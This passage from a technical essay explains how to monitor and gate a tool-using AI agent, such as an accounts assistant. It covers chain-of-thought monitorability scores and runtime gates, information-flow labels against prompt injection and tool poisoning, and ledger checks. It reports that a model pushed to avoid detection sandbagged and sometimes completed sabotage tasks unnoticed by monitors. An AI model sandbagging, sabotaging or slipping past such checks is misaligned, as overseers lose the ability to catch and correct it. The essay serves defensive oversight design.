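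- In an outcome-property test, the researchers know some property of the output by design, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model's decision made use of it.

The usual score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}.$$

The score is sensitivity, the share of violations that the monitor flags, multiplied by specificity, the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero, because its specificity is zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The score is convenient for comparing models but of limited use to someone building a gate, because monitors with the same score can differ in ways that matter a great deal to the company. A monitor that misses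 19% of violations and never raises a false alarm also scores 0.81, while the first monitor misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of other cases.

Noise can distort the score. In an intervention test, Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without, and estimate the effect as

$$\widehat{TE} = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0,$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the rates of the target behaviour with and without the change. They originally kept every problem with a positive estimate. But if the change has no real effect, the estimate will still come out positive about half the time, and the monitor then loses marks for failing to find an influence that never existed.

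Their new procedure uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count (more than 1.96 standard errors) and the rest to compute the score. Using the same runs for both would favour problems whose effects looked large by luck. In a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a model's training. Under the new procedure, too few problems showed a real effect from about step 600 onwards, so the fall was an artefact.

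Reasoning length is another possible confounder. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* notes that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so a model that writes less may score lower for that reason alone. This could distort a comparison between two models, but the terser one would still be harder to monitor.

Having a language model grade the reasoning directly takes fewer resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes grades for legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These grades can track a gradual decline in monitorability, but they don't replace testing a model that has a reason to hide something.

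### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated this difficulty as reassuring for oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026 with the release of Astra, reports that Astra can control its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast reports that the control score rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, citing OpenAI's documentation.

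OpenAI tested the consequences under two conditions. When researchers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could sandbag unnoticed and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. Monitorability also decreased in standard evaluations, where researchers did nothing to alter the signals reaching the monitor, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as calling the decrease "substantial", with scores significantly below Sol's for most output lengths.

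OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also appears better behaved than Sol, drawing about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower count would be weaker evidence if the flagging relied on reasoning that has become less revealing.

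The restriction to low-reasoning tasks also helps the accounts company less than it helps OpenAI, whose worst cases involve long and difficult plans. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate and no written reasoning. The figure was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra.

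The Astra estimate is rough, because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks. The analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. Without these, the same fit for short-answer tasks gives 2.5 hours. A reader challenged the assumption, and the analysts agreed that the lack of long tasks was a big limitation. Even the low end of their range, 8 minutes, would probably be enough time for a clerk to read an invoice and decide to pay it.

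Future designs may weaken the argument from necessity. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more steps of computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until no human could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

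OpenAI still monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, which it says takes significant computing power. It describes model alignment as its primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer. For internal use, the monitor pages people who can stop the work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This seems the right role for reasoning in the accounts company too. A warning from the monitor can hold a payment for review, but the cap should not depend on it.

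### Recognising a fault before or after it happens

Engineers had to choose where to place sensors in factories and power plants long before language-model agents existed. They often describe a plant as a discrete-event system, which changes state only when an event occurs, such as a valve opening. Some events are faults that no sensor detects directly, so the monitor has to infer them from other readings.

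Let $L$ be the set of all finite sequences of events that the system can produce, and let $f$ be a fault. Let $\text{obs}(s)$ be the sensors' record of a sequence $s$, which omits any event that no sensor detects. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995), in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*, call a fault diagnosable if a monitor can always recognise it within a bounded number of later events. Formally, there is a number $n$ such that, for every sequence $sft$ in $L$ with at least $n$ events in $t$,

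$$\forall u \in L:\; \text{obs}(u) = \text{obs}(sft) \;\Rightarrow\; f \text{ occurs in } u.$$

By that time, every sequence that fits the record contains the fault, so the monitor can be certain.

Genc and Lafortune (2009), in *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, define a stronger property. A fault is predictable if there is a number $n$ such that every sequence leading up to the fault has a beginning $t$, still free of $f$, with the following property. For every fault-free $u$ in $L$ with $\text{obs}(u) = \text{obs}(t)$,

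$$\forall v:\; \big(uv \in L \text{ and } |v| \ge n\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f \text{ occurs in } v.$$

Here the monitor knows before the fault happens that it is bound to happen within $n$ events.

Suppose the company's only sensors are the encrypted network line and a bank statement that arrives every evening. The assistant pays the printer $3,000 in the morning and $2,500 in the afternoon. The statement lists both sums, so the breach of rule A is diagnosable if the number of events in a day is limited. The breach is not predictable, because until the afternoon payment goes through, the record fits a run in which the second payment is $2,000 equally well.

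Diagnosability can be enough for a reversible effect, such as the overpayment to the printer, if $n$ is small. An irreversible effect, such as an email that discloses an employee's medical details, requires a monitor that detects the danger beforehand.

Predictability, applied literally, is too strict a requirement for an agent. The assistant may abandon a plan or propose something else, so almost no payment is certain to happen until the harness releases the call. A gate only needs to determine, when the assistant proposes an action, whether carrying it out would break the rule. For rule A, the payee, the amount and the running total are enough to determine this at the tool call. The reasoning is never enough, because a model can make either a harmless or a harmful call after the same text.

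### Choosing the fewest sensors

Every sensor costs money and requires access, so a plant's designer wants the smallest set that still makes the faults diagnosable. Known algorithms can check whether a given set is sufficient in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system's model. But Yoo and Lafortune (2002) proved in *NP-Completeness of Sensor Selection Problems Arising in Partially Observed Discrete-Event Systems* that finding the smallest set is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

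Choosing sensors is hard even in a simplified version of the problem, where each sensor catches a fixed list of hazards and the designer wants the fewest sensors that together catch them all. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete. Picking the sensor that looks best at each step can produce a larger set than necessary, because a sensor that catches many hazards may become redundant once two narrower ones are in place. With $k$ candidates there are $2^k$ possible sets, which is over a billion for 30 sensors.

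Designers can often accept a set of sensors that may not be the smallest possible. They can start with every sensor in place and remove them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal would make a fault undiagnosable. This works because adding a sensor never makes a diagnosable fault undiagnosable. The resulting set contains no unnecessary sensor, although a quite different set might have been smaller. Five observation points give only 32 combinations, so the company can check them all by hand.

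### What finer information can buy

Diagnosability concerns certainty, but rule B depends on a judge that makes mistakes. For such rules, the designer must ask how much an additional field would reduce the errors. David Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gives part of the answer. Information $I$ is a garbling of information $I'$ if someone could produce $I$ from $I'$ by deleting or scrambling parts, without any other knowledge of the truth. For example, a file's name is a garbling of the name together with the contents.

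Ray applies this result to gates. Let $\text{roc}_I(\beta)$ be the lowest false-block rate that any monitor can achieve from $I$ while missing at most a share $\beta$ of violations. If $I$ is a garbling of $I'$, then for every $\beta$,

$$\text{roc}_{I'}(\beta) \le \text{roc}_I(\beta).$$

A monitor with the finer information can always do at least as well as one with the coarser information, because it can garble its information into the coarser version and then follow the best rule for that version.

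For example, suppose an agent addresses 100 attachments to outsiders, and 10 of them contain personal data. Of those 10, 8 have risky-looking names, as do 9 of the 90 harmless files. A gate that reads only names and blocks the risky ones misses 20% of the violations and blocks 10% of the harmless files. To halve the miss rate, it would also have to block half of the remaining files at random, which would raise the false-block rate to 55%, and to miss nothing it would have to block every file. A gate that can open the files may do far better, and at worst it can match the original 20% and 10% by using only the names.

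More detailed information does not always help. Once the gate has the payee, the amount and an accurate running total, it can decide rule A without error, so seeing the assistant's reasoning cannot improve its decisions. The result also concerns the best possible monitor, whereas an actual judge may use an extra field poorly, as Ray's smaller models did when they could read the source of an instruction.

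Ray's version assumes that the gate's presence does not change the information it reads, which is doubtful when that information is a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might learn that its reasoning is being monitored, and that training directly on the reasoning text could make it a less accurate guide to the model's decisions. A company that reads reasoning today may find it less informative later, whereas the amount in a payment call has to be correct for the payment to work.

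Blackwell's order also leaves many pairs of observation points unranked. For example, the network record shows a script's connection to the bank, which the agent's reasoning may never mention, but it cannot show a motive, which the reasoning may reveal. Neither is a garbling of the other, so which is more useful depends on the hazard.

### A placement for the accounts assistant

The company wants to catch four hazards before they take effect: a payment over the cap through the bank tool, a payment made directly by a script, personal data in an email attachment, and anything sent after the user withdraws access. It considers every point in the first table except the input, which contains no action to judge.

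We assume that the harness runs outside the sandbox and handles the bank and email tools. A script in the sandbox might still reach the bank without going through the harness, perhaps with a password that someone left in a file. We also assume that all traffic leaves through one exit, where a gate cannot read encrypted contents but can identify whether a connection comes from the harness or the sandbox. Finally, we assume that when the user withdraws access, the gates at the tool call, the operating system and the exit all receive the update at once.

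In the table below, "before" means that a gate at that point can detect the hazard in time to stop it. "Warning" means that the point may provide a clue to the hazard but cannot confirm it or rule it out.

| Hazard | Reasoning | Tool call | Operating system of the sandbox | Network exit | Bank and mail records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment over the cap by the bank tool | Warning | Before | No | No | After |
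| Payment by a script | Warning | No | Before | Before | After |
| Personal data in an attachment | Warning | Before, if the gate reads the file | Warning | No | After |
| Sending after withdrawal | Warning | Before, for tools | Before, for scripts | Before | After |

The tool-call gate cannot stop a script's payment because it may read only the script's name. The operating system and the exit can both stop it by enforcing a stricter rule that lets scripts contact only a short list of addresses, none of which can make payments. For the attachment, the operating system may record that a script opened the payroll sheet before it wrote march_summary.pdf. This record is suggestive but not conclusive, because the script might have copied only the total. After withdrawal, the exit can close every connection without inspecting its contents.

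Only the tool-call gate can stop an over-cap payment through the bank tool in time, so every adequate set includes it. It cannot catch the script's payment, so one point is not enough. Adding either the operating system or the network exit covers everything that remains. The smallest sets therefore have two members, and there are two of them:

- the tool call and the sandbox's operating system;
- the tool call and the network exit.

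A monitor at the exit is probably the better choice here. It needs no software inside the sandbox, where a faulty or hostile script might interfere with it, and it provides a second check on the email tool after withdrawal. A monitor in the operating system would record more detail, including which program tried to connect and which files it had opened. A company whose scripts need many websites might prefer that detail, because a long list of permitted addresses makes a monitor at the exit less effective. Any permitted address that accepts uploads could receive personal data, as Anthropic's own address did in the Cowork exploit.

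The two gates depend on each other. The tool-call gate adds up only the payments that pass through it. If a script had paid the printer $3,000 in the morning, the gate would still have a total of zero for the printer and would allow the afternoon's $2,500 payment. Its guarantee for rule A so holds only while the exit keeps scripts from reaching the bank. The attachment check has a different weakness, which is that the judge inside the gate can be wrong even though the gate reads the file in time.

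No smallest set of monitors includes the reasoning or the bank's records, but both may be worth adding. A monitor on the reasoning might catch the fraudulent $2,000 invoice, which is outside the four hazards. The bank's records let the company check each evening that the gate's totals match the money that left the account. If the bank will also enforce a daily limit for each payee, the company should set it at $5,000, since the bank can count payments by every route and refuse one that exceeds the limit before the money moves.

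## Tying the approved call to its effects

The gate at the tool call checks requests, but the company's rules are about payments and emails. The gate's decisions determine what happens at the bank only if every payment goes through the gate and an approved request leads to nothing beyond what it describes. Otherwise, money can leave the account in breach of rule A even if the gate decides every request correctly.

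### Complete mediation

In security engineering, complete mediation is the requirement that every covered effect pass through the gate before it happens. The idea goes back to James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, which described a reference monitor, a component that must check every attempt by a program to use protected data or devices, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made complete mediation a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They also advised caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

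David and colleagues state the requirement for agents as the Effect Observability Assumption. In their model of an agent that tests websites, every outside effect is a network request, a file operation or the start of a program. They assume that every real effect corresponds to one of these events and that the monitor rules on each event before it takes place. An operator who wants to rely on the assumption has to establish three facts about the actual system:

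- The software that turns raw activity into events describes every effect correctly.
- Each event reaches the monitor in time and cannot go ahead after a refusal.
- Each event lists every disclosure that the operator wants to control.

Given the assumption, their soundness theorem covers any agent, including one that an attacker controls. Let $P$ be any finite sequence of proposed events, and let $\text{Run}_C(P)$ be the events that the monitor lets through under a contract $C$. Then

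$$\text{Run}_C(P) \models C,$$

which means that whatever gets through satisfies the contract. The proof goes through the events in order. Before anything has happened, the contract is intact. After that, a refused event changes nothing, and an allowed event has just passed the contract's tests.

In their example, the agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, to any server under its client's domain. It may send 10,000 requests in all and report only to the operator's dashboard. The agent proposes six requests:

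| | Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET a list of users from the client's data server | Allow | Server and method permitted |
| 2 | HEAD to the client's login server | Allow | Server and method permitted |
| 3 | GET an admin page from the data server, which replies with a redirect to another domain | Allow | The server requested is in scope |
| 4 | GET the page that the redirect points to | Block | Server out of scope |
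| 5 | POST an attack on the database to the data server | Block | POST not permitted |
| 6 | GET a page on an attacker's server, with data in the address | Block | Server out of scope and not an approved destination for findings |

In the redirect example, a server the agent is allowed to test sends it to an outside domain whose name differs from the client's only by an added "corp". The monitor catches this fourth request because it checks every network request separately. But many web clients follow redirects automatically. If the agent had a "fetch page" tool that did this, and the gate checked only the tool call, the gate would approve the third request and never receive the fourth. The same could happen to the accounts assistant when it downloads an invoice from a link.

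### Bounding what an approved call can do

The "fetch page" tool does more than its call describes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, turn the absence of such surprises into a formal condition. Let $S$ be the state of the agent and its surroundings, including its model, tools, memory and current task. For an action $a$, let $\text{Req}(a)$ be the set of effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and let $\text{Eff}(S,a)$ be the set that the action really produces. The condition is

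$$\text{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a).$$

Suppose the user fixes a ceiling $B$, the largest set of effects that the agent may ever produce, and that a smaller set $P \subseteq B$ is permitted at the moment. The gate admits $a$ only if $\text{Req}(a) \subseteq P$. Every admitted action then satisfies

$$\text{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P \subseteq B.$$

If the gate also mediates every effect and the agent cannot alter the gate, nothing the agent does can exceed the ceiling, so an upstream check can certify a downstream action.

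The company has to define its effects carefully before it uses this result. In the basic model, an effect has a type and the resources it touches, such as "payment" and "the printer's account". A tool that pays the printer twice, or pays ten times the sum, therefore produces the same set of effects as a tool that pays the right sum once. For rule A, the approved effect has to be something like "one payment of $3,000 to this account".

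The condition depends on $S$, so a request that was a reliable bound may stop being one when $S$ changes. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which a coding agent may read a repository, edit its source files and run tests, but has no tool that uses the network. The harness then loads a new network service without notifying the monitor. The agent runs the tests, configured to send their output to the new service. The request mentions only a local test, so the monitor approves it, and data leaves the machine. The agent can repeat this any number of times. The monitor's rules are correct and it applies them correctly, but its information about the tools is out of date.

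To prevent this, the harness has to report every relevant change to the gate before the next call, and the gate has to determine again what each call can do. Comparing lists of tools is not enough, because an unchanged local wrapper may call a different program on a remote server. Invalidating the approval after any change to the agent's state would catch every relevant change, but would also stop the agent for many harmless updates. For the accounts assistant, it seems reasonable to fix the version of the payment tool and require a new review whenever that version changes. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model without measurements, so it remains unknown how often real harnesses change tools without notifying the monitor.

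### Other processes and other routes

After the gate approves a script, the script can start other programs. Since no procedure can predict what every script will do, the practical remedy is to confine the script so that it and everything it starts can affect the world only through the gate. David and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. WebAssembly is a format for programs that can use only the functions their host supplies. Seccomp, a Linux feature, restricts which requests a process can make to the operating system. Child processes inherit the restrictions, so a script can't escape them by starting another program. Confinement fails if a tool can load code into the core of the operating system or use the hardware directly, and the soundness theorem then doesn't apply because its main assumption is false.

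Confining scripts does not help if another tool can reach the bank. For example, if the assistant has a browser with a saved login, it could make a payment there without calling the payment tool. The company could try to find and block every such route, but it would have to search again each time it added a tool.

A better remedy is to give the bank's credentials only to the gate. The assistant, its tools and its scripts never hold them, so the bank refuses any payment that doesn't come through the gate. Anthropic's repair to Cowork relied on a session token in a similar way. The company still has to make sure that no other credential can move the money. An employee's password in a shared spreadsheet would reopen the second route, and a direct debit that the printer set up last year needs no action by the assistant.

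### When the facts change after the check

Suppose invoices for $3,000 and $2,500 from the printer arrive together, and the assistant proposes both payments at once. The gate reads a total of zero for each:

$$0 + 3{,}000 \le 5{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 + 2{,}500 \le 5{,}000.$$

The gate approves both requests, and the printer receives $5,500. Each check was correct when the gate made it, but the first approval changed the total that the second check relied on. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The gate can avoid it by making the check and the addition to the total one atomic step, so that it can't read the total for another request in between. It then checks the $2,500 request only after the total has reached $3,000, and refuses it.

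Agents are especially prone to these errors because they often read something with one tool call, think about it, and act on it with another. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and contain no injection attack. They judged by hand that 56 were exposed, meaning that an earlier call read something and a later call relied on its staying unchanged. This figure counts opportunities for error, not how often anyone could exploit them.

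They then tried three remedies, using GPT-4o as the agent's model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of exposed plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tools based on the tools' descriptions, without access to the user's request. It detected 25% of the exposed sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

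Combining risky pairs of tools into one shortened the gap much more. With all three remedies, the average time between check and use fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. The share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The initial 12% seems low given that 55 of 66 plans were exposed, and it may include only the vulnerabilities that the weak automatic monitor could find.

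A gap of 0.08 seconds makes an accidental change much less likely, but an attacker's program that watches for the first call may still have time to act. Fusing tools also prevents the model from reasoning between the calls, so it suits only pairs in which the second call needs no judgement.

Browser agents have a similar problem with web pages that change while the model is deciding where to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes checking the page immediately before each action and pausing to tell the user if it has changed. The check compares the page's underlying structure and its layout, because an overlay can put a different button under the same point on the screen. It also compares the text, because the account number on a payment page could change while the "Pay" button stays in place.

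### Approvals for exact values, used once

The company can prevent many of these errors by making each approval specify the exact account or file involved. Suppose the gate approves a payment to "the printer" and the payment tool later looks up the account number in the supplier register. Anyone who edits the register in between can redirect the money. The gate should look up the number itself and approve a payment to that exact account. It should also approve an email attachment by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, instead of by its name. The mail tool can then reject a file whose hash doesn't match.

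Domain names need the same treatment. In David and colleagues' system, software translates the permitted names into IP addresses before the monitor uses them, and keeps those addresses fixed for a stated period. If a name later points to a different address, the operator must confirm again that the contract covers the right machines.

An approval should also work only once. The gate can give each approval a unique number and an expiry time, and the bank can refuse to pay twice under the same number. Even without an attacker, the tool may retry a payment if the connection fails after the bank has paid but before the tool receives the reply. Without the number, the bank would treat the retry as a new payment.

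Exact values do not help when the fact that changes is outside the call. In the earlier example, the user withdraws access after the gate has approved an email but before the mail server sends it. The recipient, text and attachment all still match the approval. To enforce rule C, the mail server has to check access again when it sends the email. A withdrawal could still arrive between that check and the sending, unless the server performs both as one atomic step. A fresh check at the service is the strongest available because the service controls when the action takes effect.

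### Remote servers that do something else

The company cannot confine a program on someone else's computer. Suppose a small payments firm runs an MCP server that forwards the assistant's payments to the bank. The server receives an approved call to pay the printer $3,000 but sends the bank an order to pay $3,300, or to pay a different account. The gate has checked the right request, but $\text{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a)$ is false, and inspecting the tool call would not reveal this.

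*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives some indication of how common untrustworthy servers are. The largest study it surveys examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found that 7.2% had ordinary security weaknesses and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions meant to mislead the model. The figures don't show how many closed remote servers misbehave, and customers of those servers can't inspect the code, so they have to rely on the server's description.

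The bank can make its own check. The gate signs the approval with a cryptographic key that the payments firm does not have, and the firm passes the signed approval on with its order. The bank pays only if the account and amount in the order match those in the approval and nobody has used the approval before. This prevents the firm from changing or repeating the payment, though it can still delay the payment, fail to make it, or copy the company's data. The arrangement needs a bank that accepts such approvals. The company also has no further party to check the bank's conduct, so it must rely on the bank's records and the law.

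### Labels that travel with the data

Effects that each stay within their approved bounds can still be harmful in combination. Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent may be allowed both to read a secret and to send a message, and that approving these separately does not prevent it from putting the secret in the message. The gate on outgoing email has to check where the text and attachments came from.

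Information-flow control provides this by attaching labels to data and updating them as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that does this for agents. An integrity label records whether data is trusted. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources may be read only by people on both lists:

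$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}.$$

A script produced the attachment march_summary.pdf from supplier totals and the payroll sheet. The auditor may read the totals but not the payroll, so the auditor is not on the list of permitted readers for the combined file. A gate that reads only the file's name and label can block the email because whoever labelled the payroll sheet had already decided who may read it. The same rule also blocks the email if the script opened the payroll sheet but copied nothing sensitive from it, because the system cannot determine which parts of its input a script used.

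FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it and, where required, its arguments depend on trusted data. The second allows data to go to a recipient only if the data's label permits that recipient to read it.

A simple agent becomes almost useless under the policy on trusted data. Once it has read an invoice, its conversation contains untrusted text, so the system has to treat every later decision as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in named variables that the main model can pass to other tools without reading. If the content needs interpreting, a second model with no tools does this in isolation, and its answer goes into another variable. The system can also restrict the answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

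CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses a similar division. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, a quarantined model processes untrusted data without access to tools, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both systems to a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

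The company could fix the accounts assistant's plan in advance: read the invoice, identify the supplier, extract the amount, and pay. The isolated model would choose a supplier from the company's register, and the gate would take the account number from the same register. A malicious invoice could influence which supplier the company paid and how much, but it could not introduce a new account. The company would have to accept an untrusted amount, because it comes from the invoice, but rule A's cap would limit the damage. The company would still pay a false invoice from a registered supplier if the amount was within the cap.

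### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent without policy checks. Hiding untrusted data in variables, still without policy checks, reduced this to 21. With the checks on, they counted none. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and judged that they were not real successes.

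The zero is partly due to how they assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack arrived in data already labeled untrusted. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from. The result is therefore better evidence that the mechanism works than of how many attacks it would stop in a real deployment.

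The checks also prevent the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. These are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack, using GPT-4o:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more of its tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks. In banking, it completes a little over half of the tasks, while an agent without protection completes nearly all of them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL's task performance is comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but gives no figures.

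Better models help in some areas. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Banking has less room for improvement because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of banking tasks as ones where the right steps depend on the data. A model that completed all the others would reach only 56%, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.5%. To go much further, the company would probably have to loosen the policy, for example by accepting restricted answers from the isolated model, an option that the tested version of FIDES left out.

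Labels also track data only when the agent passes it along directly, so an outsider may still learn something from the agent's choices. If the assistant books a temporary worker whenever an employee is on sick leave, the agency can infer the absence from the booking, even though it received no labelled data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any outside action after the agent had read something confidential.

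### Checking the result at the far end

Checks before an action cannot show that the action then happened as intended. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, explains why, using the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The file can be damaged on either disk, in either computer's memory or on the network, and a more reliable network addresses only the last of these. The sure way to detect damage is to read the finished copy back from the destination disk and compare its checksum, a number computed from the contents, with the original's. Checks along the way can make failures less frequent, but they do not replace this final comparison.

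"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network in which every link between machines had its own checksum, so programmers assumed their files were safe. One machine swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between one link's check and the next. The swaps corrupted part of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

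The payment tool's "paid" response shows only that the tool reported success, so the company should check the bank's ledger to confirm that the money moved. After each payment, it should read the entry back from the ledger and compare the account, amount and approval number with what the gate approved. The check should use a separate, read-only connection to the bank, because a payment tool that gives a false result, whether by fault or by design, could give the same result again when queried.

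An agent can also check a tool's reply as soon as it arrives. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, address replies that have the expected format but the wrong content, such as a negative price or a stored error page. Their software learns rules from runs in which the tools worked properly, for example that a price is always positive, that a status is one of a few words, or that a field in the reply equals the matching field in the call. When a reply breaks a rule, the monitor adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. This is a passive monitor rather than a gate, because the agent can ignore the note.

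The main test used ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools return deliberately faulty results. Four models each attempted 80 tasks, with and without the monitor. They completed 35 of 320 attempts (10.9%) without it and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with it. The warning alone made no measurable difference. When the researchers removed the list of alternative tools from the monitor's note, completion fell back to the level without a monitor, and restoring the list raised it by 11.4 percentage points.

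For the accounts company, the detection rate matters more than the number of tasks completed. In a check on ToolMaze, the monitor flagged about 80% of faults, with false alarms on 1.4% of correct results. It flagged only about 46% of a set of faults adapted from real incidents by someone who had not seen the monitor's rule types. It found 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 that were hidden in plausible text. Panthi and Abdelfattah excluded hostile tools from their study. A hostile payment tool could report the approved amount even if it had paid a different one, so the company still needs to read the ledger.

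### One payment from approval to ledger

At 10:00, the assistant proposes paying the printer's $3,000 invoice. We assume the bank accepts signed approvals and offers a separate connection for reading the ledger. Each row shows a fault that the checks above it would miss.

| Check | What it establishes | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the arguments | The account number comes from the supplier register | An account number planted in the invoice |
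| Gate on the tool call | $0 + 3{,}000 \le 5{,}000$, and the total is now $3,000 | Another payment that takes the day's total over the cap |
| Credentials held by the gate | The bank accepts no payment by another route | A script that tries to pay the printer separately |
| Signed approval, checked by the bank | The account and amount are the approved ones, and the approval is unused and still valid | A payment tool that changes the amount or pays twice |
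| Outcome monitor on the reply | The account and amount in the reply match the call | A stored reply from an earlier payment |
| Ledger read back | The ledger has exactly one entry for this approval, with the right account and amount | A reply of "paid" for a payment that never happened |

The checks up to and including the bank's own can stop a bad payment. The outcome monitor and the ledger can reveal a fault only afterwards, but they also keep the gate's later decisions correct. Suppose the connection fails at 10:01 and no reply arrives. The bank may or may not have paid, so the gate should leave the total at $3,000. If it reset the total to zero and the payment had gone through, it would wrongly approve the $2,500 invoice after lunch.

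The gate should then look for the approval number in the ledger. If the entry is there, the payment is complete and the assistant doesn't need to retry. If the entry is missing, the bank may just be slow. The tool can safely try again with the same approval, because the bank will not pay twice under one number. The gate can release the $3,000 only after the approval has expired and the bank has confirmed that no payment is pending.

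The ledger might also show a different amount from the one approved. If the bank mistakenly paid $3,300, the company can ask for $300 back, but it should set the day's total to $3,300 immediately. The printer can then receive at most $1,700 more today. A gate that counted the approved amount instead would allow another $2,000, and the total could reach $5,300.

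## Recording tool use

When an auditor asks in September why the company paid the printer $3,000 in March, nobody can repeat the run or the gate's decision. The company can answer only from records its software made at the time. Those records have to contain enough for a stranger to check the decision, and the company has to show that they are complete and unaltered.

### One complete record

A full record of the printer's payment might look like this:

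| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 4812 | Whether an earlier record is missing |
| Caller | Accounts assistant, version 3.2, in run 77, for the office manager | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Parent call | Call 14, which read invoice 2291 | What came before the payment |
| Tool | Bank payment tool, version 2.1, with a hash of its code | What the call could do |
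| Exact arguments | Pay $3,000.00 to account 20447193, from the supplier register | Whether the bank paid the same sum to the same account |
| Authority | The office manager's permission of 2 March to pay registered suppliers, still valid at 10:00:02 | Whether anyone had allowed the assistant to act |
| Verdict | Allowed under version 5 of rule A; the printer's total was $0 and is now $3,000; approval 9310 | Whether the gate applied the right rule to the right figures |
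| Result | Reply of "paid"; one matching entry in the ledger | Whether the payment happened |
| Times | Proposed 10:00:01, approved 10:00:02, reply 10:00:04, ledger read 10:01:10 | The order of events |
| Child calls | Bank request 501, ledger query 502 | What the call set off |

The gate records everything up to and including the verdict before it releases the payment. Other software adds the rest later as new entries under the same call number, so nobody has to edit an old entry.

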